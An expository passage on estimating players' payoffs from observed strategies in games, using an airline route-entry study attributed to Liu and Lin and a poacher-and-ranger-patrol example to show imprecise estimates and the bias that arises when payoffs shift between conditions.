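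The equations fixed 42 of 48 unknowns, but the estimates were too imprecise to reveal much about the size of Southwest's effect on American's payoffs. Even the best-measured payoff difference that depended on Southwest had a confidence interval 52.7 units of log-odds wide. That is nearly six times the range of American's observed behaviour, which was 8.9 units and could run from about a 1% to a 99% chance of serving a route. The data did not rule out that American's payoffs are independent of Southwest.

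Narrowing the interval to 8.9 would take about (52.7/8.9)² ≈ 35 times as much information. Liu and Lin describe this as a benchmark, not a number of routes to collect. Multiplying the 241 routes by 35 would give more than 8,000, but 40 cities form only 780 pairs. An analyst would gain more from a period in which Southwest entered or left many routes.

### The payoffs themselves must stay fixed

Each of these inferences combines observations from different conditions, so it requires the player's payoffs to be the same in all of them. Liu and Lin assume this, along with a constant discount factor, and warn that differences between markets or years are not automatically informative.

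Even a small change in the prizes can cause large errors in the estimates, as the earlier comparison of a 60% and a 50% patrol shows. Suppose the prizes are 6 and 4 during the first patrol, but the northern prize has fallen to 5 by the second. The poacher's log-odds are then 0.5 × (5 − 4) = 0.5 instead of 1. An observer who assumes fixed prizes combines this with the ratio of 1.5 from the first patrol and estimates prizes of 3 and 2. Both estimates are half the original prizes, although only the northern prize fell, and only by a sixth.

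Groups of markets can also differ in composition. Suppose a rival airline serves 90% of business routes and 50% of holiday routes every year. If business routes make up 80% of one group and 20% of another, the rival will appear active with probability 82% in the first group and 58% in the second. Its strategy hasn't changed, and the player's payoffs probably differ between the two kinds of route. In the airline data, fuel prices and the mix of routes differed between the groups, so Liu and Lin regard the measured variation as an upper limit on the useful variation.

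An observer who has data from more conditions than the minimum can check whether any single set of payoffs fits them all. If none does, the payoffs may have changed or the model of choice may be wrong, and this check doesn't show which.

The best evidence that payoffs stayed fixed is a known cause that affects only one part of the game. If a flood closes the rangers' road to the North but not the poacher's paths, the patrol's strategy changes but the prizes probably stay the same. A rise in the price of ivory would increase the prizes and might also lead the park to move its patrols, so the observer could not use the new patrols to infer the earlier prizes.
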